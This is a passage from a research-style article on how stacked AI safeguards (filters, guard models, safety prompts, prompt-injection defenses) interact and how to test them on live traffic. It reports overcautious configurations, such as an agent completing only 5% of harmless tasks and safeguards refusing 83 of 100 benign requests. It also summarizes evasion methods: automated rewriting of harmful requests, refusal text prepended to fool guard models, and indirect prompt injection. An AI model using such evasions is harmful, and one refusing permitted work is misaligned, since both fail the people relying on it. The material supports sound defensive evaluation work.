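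Retuning another safeguard can also invalidate the certificate. If an earlier filter is loosened, attacks it used to stop will reach the certified filter, which may miss more of them. The guarantee therefore applies only to one filter in one configuration, and certifying a whole system would mean testing complete configurations end to end.

Search is most useful when there are too many possibilities to test, as with the wording of a prompt. With three thresholds and stored scores, a computer can try every combination. For a few on-off switches, a factorial experiment can find the best combination and show why it works. In all these cases, the score used to select a configuration is a poor estimate of how it will perform. An operator who keeps searching needs a steady supply of labeled harmful requests that were not used in earlier rounds.

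## How strongly do safeguards affect one another?

All four views depend on how strongly real safeguards interact. Two filters may miss the same harmful requests. One safeguard may alter the text that the next one receives. A safety prompt may change how the model words its answers, and so how a filter scores them. Researchers have measured all three effects, though mostly on stored prompts and on small or inexpensive models.

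### Filters that miss the same requests

Filters A and B from the earlier example, which each miss 20% of harmful requests, together miss 4% if their errors are independent and 20% if their errors coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

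p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For filters A and B, this comes to 4% plus ρ times 16%.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Both filters miss | Filter B's reduction when A is on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 points | 64 points |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 points | 68 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points | 72 points |
| 1 | 20% | 0 points | 80 points |

Overlap between the filters' errors therefore increases an interaction that is already large in percentage points, and it is the only source of interaction when effects are measured as ratios. If the errors are independent, filter B cuts the harmful-answer rate to a fifth of its previous level whether or not filter A is on. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, filter B cuts the rate only to three-fifths when filter A is on.

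Filters together block fewer legitimate requests when their errors overlap. If two filters each wrongly block 3% of legitimate requests, together they block 5.91% if their errors are independent and only 3% if they block the same requests.

An operator can estimate ρ by sending the same stored harmful requests through both filters and counting the ones both miss, but the result is easy to misread. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. They took 100 harmful requests and used an automated search to rewrite each one until it got past a given safeguard or the search ran out of attempts. They then sent 800 of the resulting prompts through every safeguard. Two filters had a correlation of 1.00, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts, so the figure is not evidence that they catch the same attacks.

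When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations also looked high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that did not include the guard model, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The experiment could not show that any two safeguards shared a blind spot.

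Chance in the attack also distorts predictions about combined safeguards. When two weak filters were attacked separately, both attacks succeeded on 65% of requests, while an attack on the two filters together succeeded on 72%. The need to succeed twice could explain this whole difference. With no safeguards, each run of the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, and by the formula above, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%, which is just as large a gap. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards.

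The guard model did most of the work. These are the shares of harmful requests that the attack got answered:

| | Without guard model | With guard model |
|---|---|---|
| **Other six safeguards off** | 74% | 3.0% |
| **Other six safeguards on** | 57% | 2.3% |

The other six safeguards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 17 percentage points without the guard model and by less than one point with it. The relative reduction was about 23% in both columns, so the interaction is large when measured in points but almost absent when measured as a ratio. However, the right-hand column has only nine and seven successes in 300 attempts, so the true ratio there could easily be quite different.

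This ranking of safeguards changed when the attack changed. In a second experiment, another language model rewrote the requests after reading the target's replies. It got 22% of them answered by the unprotected model and 19% with the guard model in place. A safety prompt that had made no difference to the first attack cut the second one's success to 7%. The second attack made far fewer attempts per request, which could explain its lower overall success but not why the guard model did worse against it. An operator who had kept only the guard model after the first experiment would have had little protection against the second attack.

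### When one safeguard changes what the next receives

Overlap describes filters that all judge the same text. But many safeguards change the text by rewriting it, adding instructions or removing parts, and their combined effect can be larger than the effect of any one alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. Independent errors would have produced 81 refusals, but the safeguards' errors overlapped. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83 requests, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard on its own.

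The proposed explanation is that two of the safeguards change how the model answers instead of only blocking or passing a request. One adds a prompt that encourages refusal. The other scrambles some characters in several copies of the request and takes a majority vote among the answers. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer refusals than these borderline requests. Still, the difference between 60 and 83 is hard to attribute to chance, and it recurred in all three repetitions.

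In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested combinations more systematically. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file, message or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. They built 13 safeguards against it and compared 66 configurations, including the unprotected agent. They ran each configuration 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one, on tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

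One configuration used four safeguards in sequence. The first marks text from outside sources with a special string. The second neutralizes suspicious text in the agent's tool results, the third checks each action before the agent takes it, and the fourth removes anything in the tool results that looks like a command. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Safeguards running | Tasks completed |
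|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| First and second | 57.5% |
| Third and fourth | 50% |
| All four | 5% |

With all four safeguards, the agent completed two of the 40 tasks (5%). It would have completed about 36% if the two pairs had acted independently, so that their effects multiplied, and 27.5% if their losses had added up in percentage points. The interaction is therefore large on both scales.

None of the attacks succeeded against this configuration, but the agent was hardly doing anything that an attacker could exploit. A team that measured only attacks would have considered the configuration perfect. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for specific configurations, the attacks succeeded against all four safeguards in 8% of runs, the same rate as against a much lighter pair of safeguards with which the agent had completed 77.5% of its tasks.

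Three of the researchers then compared each of the 38 failed tasks with runs of the same task under fewer safeguards. They attributed 30 failures (79%) to interactions between safeguards and six to a single safeguard, and could not classify two. The 79% rate is not typical of safeguards, because the researchers chose this configuration for its perfect security and very poor performance.

Individual failures can have small causes. One task asked the agent to copy a seven-character title from one file to another. The command remover ignores text shorter than eight characters, but the marking safeguard had already added its string to the title, which made it long enough to check. The remover then deleted half the title as a suspected command. Running the two safeguards in the opposite order solved the problem. In another task, the marking safeguard added its string to a file's identification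 number, and the agent could no longer find the file.

Chen and colleagues repaired some of the damage without removing any safeguard. With four safeguards in place, they kept the information about where each piece of text came from even after the system had cleaned the text. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 5% to 35%, close to the 36% expected if the safeguards had acted independently, and the standard attacks still failed every time. Interactions of this kind are partly software faults, which finding the best threshold for each safeguard would not have fixed.

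The order of safeguards is therefore also a setting, though operators rarely list it as one. Earlier work found that order also matters for changes to the model itself. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three techniques: editing individual facts in a model, compressing it to reduce the cost of running it, and making it forget dangerous knowledge. For one pair of editing and compression methods, reversing the order changed the success of the edits by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general knowledge test showed almost no difference between the two orders, so a team that relied on it would have missed the interaction.

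These techniques alter the model's internal numbers, and prompts and filters do not, so the 417 results can't be used to estimate how often filters interact. The results matter to an operator mainly when the company compresses or retrains the model behind its filters. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that compression often weakened the other two techniques.

Stacked safeguards can also have almost no effect on one another. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four safeguards for an AI agent's long-term memory on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Running all four caused no detectable loss of accuracy, and their increases in token use added up. One safeguard used 1.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), another used 3.0% more, and all four together used 4.5% more.

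The safeguards had little opportunity to interact, because two never fired and a third blocked only nine of 2,250 messages. Bhowmik warns that the result may not hold for traffic that triggers the safeguards more often. The experiment could also have missed accuracy losses of a few percentage points. Still, most traffic on a public service is harmless, so filters that seldom fire on harmless messages probably have few chances to interact in normal use. Interactions are concentrated in the small share of requests that set off several safeguards.

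### When a prompt changes the wording of answers

In safety prompts, operators often instruct the model to refuse, warn or explain its limits. These instructions change the style of the answers that an output filter has to check, even when the substance is the same.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested whether style alone can mislead guard models. They inserted a short, polite refusal into answers already labeled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They then measured how often a guard model that had correctly flagged the original answer called the edited one harmless. They tried three different refusals on each answer, one at a time, and counted the guard model as misled if any of them changed its verdict.

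Adding a refusal to the start of harmful answers changed WildGuard-7B's verdict on 38% of them in one test set. Neutral sentences in the same place changed fewer than 1% of verdicts, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The effect varied across the nine guard models in the study. Two changed their verdicts on only 5% or 6% of answers, about as often as after neutral sentences. Within a family of guard models, the smaller version was usually more vulnerable.

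The training data probably explains this. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". A model trained on these examples can learn that refusal language means a response is safe, regardless of what follows it. The two least affected guard models were trained on data with a wider variety of safe answers, such as explanations of possible harm and offers of other help.

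Answers that refuse and then comply also occur outside laboratory tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a filter for model answers, lists them among the genuine errors of the filter's earlier version. To correct these errors, its developers trained the filter on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with similar wording and length. About half of the unsafe answers began with something harmless, such as a refusal or a caveat. Feng and colleagues instead switched off a small set of components inside seven existing guard models, which reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16% to 3% in the same test set.

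Neither study tested a safety prompt together with a filter, but their results suggest how the two could work against each other. Suppose half of harmful requests produce a harmful draft and the output filter misses 20% of those drafts, so 10% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. A new safety prompt cuts harmful drafts to 30% of requests, but the remaining ones often open with a refusal, and the filter now misses 40% of them. The harmful-answer rate rises to 12%, although without the filter the same prompt would have lowered it from 50% to 30%.

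Such a prompt backfires when it raises the filter's miss rate by a larger factor than it reduces the number of harmful drafts. In the example, the prompt reduces harmful drafts by a factor of 1.67, so it backfires if the miss rate rises above 33%. An operator who tested the prompt only on the model without the filter would not detect this problem.

The format of an answer can matter as well as its tone. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested a set of safeguards around AI agents operating a simulated control room. With GPT-5.4 mini as the operator, switching the safeguards on lowered the attackers' success rate by 17 points in one setup and 11 in another. With Claude Haiku 4.5, switching them on raised it by 10 points. This may be because the safeguards recognize structured outputs, such as a formal request for an action, while Haiku wrote more of its harmful responses as ordinary prose. That would explain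 why the safeguards failed to help, but not why attacks succeeded more often, so chance or some other mechanism probably contributed.

Prompts also interact with the model's trained tendency to refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tried 11 safeguards separately on six open models. One of them, PriorityGoal, is a prompt that tells the model to put safety first. It reduced the share of unsafe questions that a DeepSeek model answered from 18% to 7.5%, but raised the share that a Llama model answered from 7.5% to 26%. A prompt that worked well with one model may therefore do harm if the same prompt is kept when the model is replaced.

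Even two parts of the same prompt can interact. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) added example conversations to two kinds of safety prompt. On average, the examples increased effectiveness by 2.0% for prompts that assign the model a role, but reduced it by 6.6% for prompts that give it task instructions. An operator who tested the examples with only one kind of prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

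### A prompt and a filter in the same experiment

Abdulkadir's search over 48 configurations is one of the few published experiments that vary a safety prompt and a filter together and report every combination. Readers can check its results table for interactions that the study did not analyze. One of the four prompt snippets, JB2, tells the model not to comply with requests to role-play an unsafe system. The figures below show the share of harmless prompts for which the classifier flagged the result as harmful, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three snippets.

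| | Filter off | "Mild" filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Without JB2** | 43.5% | 22.25% |
| **With JB2** | 35.0% | 23.0% |

With the filter off, JB2 lowers the share by 8.5 points, or about a fifth. With the "mild" filter on, JB2 raises it by 0.75 points, which is practically no change. The interaction is therefore 9.25 points, and it is also present on a ratio scale. Apparently, the filter already catches most of the answers that JB2 would have prevented.

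This result is only suggestive. Each average covers 400 answers, but every configuration used the same 50 harmless prompts, so there are far fewer than 400 independent observations. Even if all the answers were independent, the interaction would be only about two standard errors from zero. A drop of 8.5 points corresponds to about four prompts out of 50, and another set of prompts might not show it.

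The eight comparisons behind the average also vary widely. With the filter off, adding JB2 lowered the flagged share in six of them, by up to 22 points, made no difference in the seventh, and raised the share by 8 points in the eighth. Of the four snippets, JB2 has the largest estimated interaction with the filter, compared with roughly 2 to 4 points for the other three. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large.

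The flagged share also does not measure the benign refusal rate, which could have risen while the flagged share fell. The same classifier both filters and judges the answers, so some overlap between JB2 and the filter is almost guaranteed. Testing several hundred prompts with a separate judge would show whether the pattern is real.

### How common are strong interactions?

These experiments show that safeguards can interact strongly, but researchers often chose which safeguards to test because they expected problems between them. No survey of randomly chosen safeguards exists, so an operator who wants a base rate for strong interactions has to use one from another field.

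In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006), Li, Sudarsanam and Frey analyzed 113 data sets from engineering experiments. They called an effect active if it was large enough to stand out from the noise. In their tables, 41% of main effects and 11% of two-way interactions were active. When both settings in a pair had active main effects, 33% of the interactions were active.

By contrast, when Microsoft searched for interactions between web tests, it flagged at most about one comparison in 50,000 for any product. The engineering rate is over 5,000 times higher, but the two figures measure different things.

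Engineers usually choose a handful of settings on one machine or process because they expect all of them to affect the same result. Most of Microsoft's pairs were probably unrelated, and they had to meet a much stricter standard of evidence. Engineers also tend to make large changes, such as doubling a speed, while web tests typically involve small ones, and interactions shrink faster than main effects as changes get smaller.

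Safeguards resemble the parts of a machine because they act on the same request. Operators also tend to keep only safeguards that do something on their own, so 33% is a better starting estimate than 11% for the share of pairs that interact. Seven settings form 21 pairs, which would mean about seven active interactions at 33%, compared with two or three at 11%.

The engineering rate should still be only a starting point. It is too low for strong filters' effects on harmful requests, because those effects almost always interact when measured in percentage points. It is probably too high for benign refusals when each filter only blocks or passes a request and rarely makes a mistake. This second point doesn't apply to prompts and other safeguards that change the text or the way the model answers, as the jump from 60 to 83 refusals showed.

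How strongly safeguards affect one another also depends on the size of the adjustment. Switching a filter on or replacing a safety prompt is a large change, like those in engineering experiments. Moving a threshold from 80 to 79 is closer to a typical web test, and its interactions will usually be too small to matter for that one decision. But a long series of small moves can add up to a large change, and an interaction that was negligible at each step may be important by the end.

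Even a strong interaction does not necessarily trap an operator who changes one setting at a time. Chen and colleagues' results may include a real case of such a trap, in which one safeguard limits which tools the agent can use and the other puts markers around text from outside sources. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| | All tools available | Tools limited |
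|---|---|---|
| **No markers** | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| **Markers** | 48.3% | 75.0% |

Either safeguard alone reduces the number of completed tasks, but the two together increase it. The interaction is 75.0 − 52.9 − 48.3 + 63.8 = 37.6 points, far larger than the main effects of about 8 points for limiting tools and 3 for markers. An operator who judged each safeguard separately, and only by completed tasks, would reject both and stay at 63.8%. The operator would also miss the drop in the attackers' success rate from 13.3% to 0.4% when both are used.

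The advantage in completed tasks may be partly luck. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of runs, the agent with both safeguards completed 64.6% of attacked tasks, barely more than the unprotected agent had in the first set. If the other three figures held, the interaction would still be about 27 points, but using both safeguards instead of neither would raise task completion by less than one point.

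## Can results be compared when the traffic keeps changing?

Researchers measured most of these interactions on stored prompts, which stay the same from one configuration to the next. A live service has nonstationary traffic, meaning its mix of users, requests and attacks changes over time. If an operator changes a setting and compares this week's results with last week's, the difference therefore includes the effect of the change in traffic as well as the effect of the new setting.

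Suppose an operator changes a filter and the harmful-answer rate rises from 10% to 12%. Over the same period, harmful requests fall from 2% of traffic to 1%, perhaps because one group of attackers lost interest.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests per 10,000** | 200 | 100 |
| **Share answered** | 10% | 12% |
| **Harmful answers per 10,000 requests** | 20 | 12 |

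Harmful answers drop by 40% although protection has weakened. With the old filter, the second period would have had only 10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests.

Dividing by the number of harmful requests instead of all requests solves the problem here, but the operator then has to find the harmful requests, including those that no filter noticed. The mix of attacks can also change. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are crude and the system answers 5% of them, while the other 10% are sophisticated and it answers 55%. The harmful-answer rate is 10%. A better filter cuts the rates for crude and sophisticated attacks to 4% and 50%, but sophisticated attacks grow to 20% of harmful requests. The overall rate rises to 13.2%, and the operator may well remove the better filter as a result.

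The adaptive plan compares each trial with the best earlier score, so someone following it could mistake several weeks of easier traffic for a series of successful changes.

### How AI traffic changes

Large shifts in what people ask are normal. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses a public collection of chatbot logs, found that writing often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. Users later turned more to conversational and personal topics. A new model can also change the mix of topics. In the logs behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% higher, though some of these differences may reflect the passage of time.

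An operator who follows a fixed group of users would miss much of the change in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that trends in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot came from differences between people who started at different times, while individual users changed little. The operator therefore has to keep adding new users to any comparison that runs for months.

Harmful traffic can change without changing the overall figures much. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to update toxicity filters, gives coded language and abuse aimed at particular groups as examples of harm that may grow while the overall text changes only modestly. A weekly chart of topics would probably not show this growth.

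### When random assignment misleads

An A/B test avoids the before-and-after problem because both versions receive traffic at the same time. Ronny Kohavi of Microsoft (2009) said in a talk that only the change or chance can explain a difference, since everything else affects both versions.

Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, point out that a randomized test withstands changing conditions because each version's chance of selection stays constant throughout. But operators often change that chance on purpose through ramp-up, in which they start a risky new version on a small share of traffic and raise the share if nothing goes wrong.

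Suppose a service gets a million requests a day. On the first day, 2% of requests are harmful and the new version gets 10% of traffic. On the second day, 0.5% are harmful and the new version gets 50%. The old version answers 10% of harmful requests and the new one answers 12%.

| | Old version: requests | Old version: harmful answers | New version: requests | New version: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
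| **Day 1** | 900,000 | 1,800 (20 per 10,000) | 100,000 | 240 (24 per 10,000) |
| **Day 2** | 500,000 | 250 (5 per 10,000) | 500,000 | 300 (6 per 10,000) |
| **Both days** | 1,400,000 | 2,050 (14.6 per 10,000) | 600,000 | 540 (9.0 per 10,000) |

The new version leaks more on both days but looks much safer in the pooled figures, because most of its traffic came on the quiet day. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. More data would not expose the error. If requests are independent, the misleading difference of 5.6 is already about 11 times its standard error.

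In a similar example from Kohavi's talk, a new version had a higher conversion rate than the old one on both Friday, when it got 1% of traffic, and Saturday, when it got 50%. But over the two days combined, its rate was 1.22% and the old version's was 1.68%. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reports that Microsoft's experimenters came across the problem after they began using ramp-up.

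### Comparing within each day

The remedy is to compare the versions within each day and then average the days, using the same weights for both versions. In the example, the new version produces 4 more harmful answers per 10,000 requests on the first day and 1 more on the second. Both days had a million requests, so they get equal weight, and the average difference is 2.5 more per 10,000.

Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Three Worlds*, a study of marketing experiments at Amazon, arrive at the same figure by estimating how each version would have done with all the traffic. If a version produces rₜ harmful answers on day t while receiving a share pₜ of requests, its estimated total is the sum of rₜ/pₜ over all days. For the new version this is 240/0.1 + 300/0.5 = 3,000, or 15 per 10,000 of the two million requests. For the old version it is 1,800/0.9 + 250/0.5 = 2,500, or 12.5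 per 10,000. A version that does better every day can't rank lower overall under this estimate.

The correction makes the result noisier. The corrected difference of 2.5 is only about three times its standard error. The first day contributes 92% of the variance because the new version had a very small share of the traffic then, and dividing by a very small share magnifies chance fluctuations.

The operator could also discard the ramp-up and analyze only the period after the shares stop changing. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) recommends that this period cover at least a full week if behavior varies by day of the week. It also warns that when people keep the version they get on their first visit, those who arrive late are mostly infrequent users. On an AI service, late arrivals might also include attackers who have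 just replaced a blocked account.

Algorithms that shift traffic toward whichever version seems to be winning have the same problem, and people may not notice it because the shares change automatically. Fiez and colleagues describe one that sent nearly all traffic to the first of two marketing messages after eight days, although the second did better on most days. In the Google blog's simulations, a popular algorithm of this kind usually chose the worse version. People use such algorithms to get more sign-ups during the test, but this one got fewer than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs.

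Operators can still use automatic search to tune safeguards despite these failures, but the raw scores of configurations tested in March can't be compared with those of configurations tested in April. If the operator includes the current configuration in both batches, the search algorithm can instead use the difference between each configuration's score and the current configuration's score in the same batch.

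### When the safeguard's effect changes

Comparing versions within each day corrects for traffic changes that affect both alike, but not for changes in a safeguard's effect. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) simulates both situations. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) shows that comparing versions within each batch of data needs no further adjustment if average results drift but the difference between versions stays the same. If the difference changes too, mixing early and late results biases the estimate, as Li (2025) warns in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*. A six-week average may not match the effect in either the first week or the week after launch.

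Whether an effect has changed also depends on how the operator measures it. In the ramp-up example, the filters performed exactly as before, and the gap in the harmful-answer rate was two percentage points on both days. But the gap in harmful answers per 10,000 requests shrank from 4 to 1.

A real change in the effect can come from the people using the system. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests classifiers on shifts ranging from ordinary rewording to text designed to defeat the filter. The effect can also change when the model is updated. If both groups get the update on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but the operator should analyze the periods before and after it separately.

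Keeping an old version running alongside the new one helps to tell these changes apart. The harmful-answer rates in this example are invented:

| | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter** | 10% | 13% |
| **New filter** | 6% | 12% |

The old filter hasn't changed, so its three-point rise must come from harder requests or from something else in the system, such as the model. The new filter's rate rose by six points, which cut its advantage from four points to one, possibly because attackers have learned to get around it. To find out whether the requests or the system changed, the operator can replay the harmful requests from week 1 through the current system. If 6% of them still get answers with the new filter, the requests have changed. If the figure has risen, the operator should look for a change in the system.

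A test on a small share of traffic can make a new filter look better than it will be after launch. When the filter covers only 5% of users, few attackers encounter it and even fewer have a reason to study it. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because attackers' incentive to study the filter changes only when everyone gets it.

### Controls from the same period

Medical researchers have a similar dispute over platform trials, in which new treatments join a trial that is already under way. Comparing a new treatment with control patients who enrolled before it joined would save time and money. But *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* explains that simply pooling these patients with later controls can bias the comparison, for instance if standard care has improved or a pandemic has begun. An operator who reuses last month's control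 group to evaluate this month's filter takes the same risk.

When the shares assigned to each treatment change during a trial, researchers can divide the trial into periods with constant shares and adjust for the period, as *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes. This is a form of blocking, or comparing treatments within groups of similar observations. The simplest version for a factorial experiment on safeguards is to run every configuration every day in fixed proportions, so that a busy or dangerous day affects all of them.

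An operator who can run only a few configurations at once has to choose which comparison to expose to changes in traffic. In the earlier example, filters A and B gave harmful-answer rates of 100% with both off, 20% with only one on and 4% with both on. Suppose the operator tests both off and both on in the first week, then each filter alone in the second, when harder attacks add five points to every rate below 100%. The two single-filter results rise to 25%. The estimated main effect of filter A is still a reduction of 48 points, because each week contributes one result with A on and one with A off, so the increase cancels out. The estimated interaction falls from 64 points to 100 − 25 − 25 + 4 = 54, because it compares one week with the other.

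The operator could instead run the two configurations with filter A off in the first week and the two with it on in the second. A change in traffic between the weeks could then distort the estimate of filter A's main effect, but not the estimates of filter B's main effect or the interaction. Either plan is better than testing the four configurations in four separate weeks, because traffic changes could then distort every comparison.

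### Switching the whole system back and forth

Splitting users into groups works only if the groups don't affect each other. Suppose the new version's lower threshold sends many more conversations to human reviewers. If both groups share reviewers, the queue grows for everyone, and the old version also looks worse than it would on its own.

A switchback experiment avoids this by switching the whole system back and forth between two versions over time. Researchers used the method in the 1930s to compare diets for dairy cows, according to *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022). Ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices, because drivers who see one price affect the market for drivers who see another. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a design in which a random draw at each possible switching point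 decides which version runs next.

The main weakness is carryover, in which one period affects the results of the next. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of this risk to the statistician William Cochran in 1939. Carryover is likely with Fable 5, because a rerouted conversation can stay with the replacement model for about an hour. If the operator switches to a looser filter during that hour, some users will still get answers from the replacement, and the looser filter will appear to reroute more conversations than it does.

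Hu and Wager recommend discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. In their model, carryover fades at least as fast as e^(−h/m), where h is the time since the switch and m is the system's mixing time. With a mixing time of one hour, at most 5% of the carryover remains after three hours. Discarding three hours from every twelve-hour period removes a quarter of the data, but in a long experiment the gain in accuracy can be much larger than this loss. Without burn-in, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long, compared with slightly more than four times as long with burn-in.

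Even a large service gets few independent comparisons this way. Two weeks of twelve-hour periods yield 28 assignments, whether the system handles a thousand requests per period or ten million. The number of observations alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a test can detect an effect, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows. Shorter periods would give more assignments but lose a larger share of the data to burn-in.

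Attackers who discover an effective wording while the loose filter is running still know it when the strict filter returns, and no burn-in removes that carryover. Hu and Wager's model assumes that the influence of past periods fades, so it excludes effects that persist or accumulate. The strict filter would perform worse because of what attackers learned under the loose one, and the test would understate its benefit. A regular timetable would be worse, because attackers could wait for the loose filter. Random switching makes the schedule harder to predict, but an attacker can still probe the system to find out which filter is running.

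Switchbacks are therefore better suited to measuring effects that disappear quickly, such as delays or wrongful refusals, than to measuring how well safeguards resist people who learn. They also measure effects only under the conditions during the test. As Hu and Wager note, an experiment in December 2025 measures the effect for that month, with its own holidays and weather, which may differ from the effect over a whole year.

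### Keeping a small group on the old version

To find out whether an effect lasts, an operator can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version after everyone else has switched to the new one. Web companies call this a holdback or holdout group. Long-running groups that never receive new features are common in online testing, according to *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026).

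On most consumer products, running a test longer rarely reverses its result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions they list are closer to safeguards. Facebook kept one group of users on a ranking system with fewer checks for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdback group, which didn't get the change. In both cases,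 a short test would have made the quality checks look harmful. A stricter AI filter might also annoy users at first and gain their trust later, though these results come from ranking posts and videos, not refusing requests.

Holdback groups need to be large enough to include a useful number of harmful requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and holds back 1% of its traffic. The group sends about 3,000 harmful requests a month. At a harmful-answer rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.55 percentage points, so the operator could detect a large loss of protection but not a small one. The group also keeps the old safeguards, which the operator believes are worse, and an old filter may become dangerous once attackers learn how to defeat it.

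When the rest of the service keeps changing, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates. It would show whether a year of tuning had improved the system, but not which change was responsible. If the changes interact, a series of separate tests cannot establish whether the system improved overall. Sigerson and colleagues say that identifying interactions between successive refinements is an open problem.

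### Three changes to Claude Code

Problems in a live AI product can be hard to trace, as an episode in the spring of 2026 shows. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was getting worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes concerned speed, cost and length rather than safeguards, but operators adjust prompts and defaults for safety in much the same way.

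| Start | What changed | End |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | The default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, went from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | The software began clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug repeated this on every later turn | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages | April 20 |

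The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. The first change didn't affect people who chose their own effort setting, and the second didn't affect people who never left a session idle. Anthropic wrote that each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first the company could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

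Before-and-after comparisons would have been hard to interpret on several of these dates. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, anyone returning to an idle session still encountered the bug. Anthropic added the prompt line on the same day Opus 4.7 arrived, so a user who switched models that day could not tell which of the two had changed the answers.

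Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One was internal and involved message queuing. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Teams usually assume that overlapping tests won't interfere with each other, but here one of them hid a bug that was affecting customers.

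Anthropic called the idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), an independent developer, disagreed in his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, saying he had 11 such sessions open and estimating that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. The company's own testing can be a poor guide to how common a condition is among users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also attributes the delay to staff using different builds from the public.

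A holdback group on the early-March version might have revealed the decline sooner, but averaging over all sessions would still have diluted the bug's effect. If a problem affects one session in ten, its effect on the overall average is a tenth of its effect on those sessions, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. Comparing only the idle sessions in the two groups would avoid most of this dilution, but someone would have to think of checking them separately.

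The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line. Fixed evaluations had made the results comparable from week to week, but the original set was too narrow for the drop to show up.

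Removing lines one at a time measures each line's effect while all the others remain, so it can mislead if lines interact. Suppose two lines are both instructions for the model to be brief, and either one is enough to lower a score by 3%. Removing one changes nothing because the other still has its full effect, so both appear harmless. If instead the lines lower the score only when both are present, removing either one restores the whole 3%, so each appears fully responsible.

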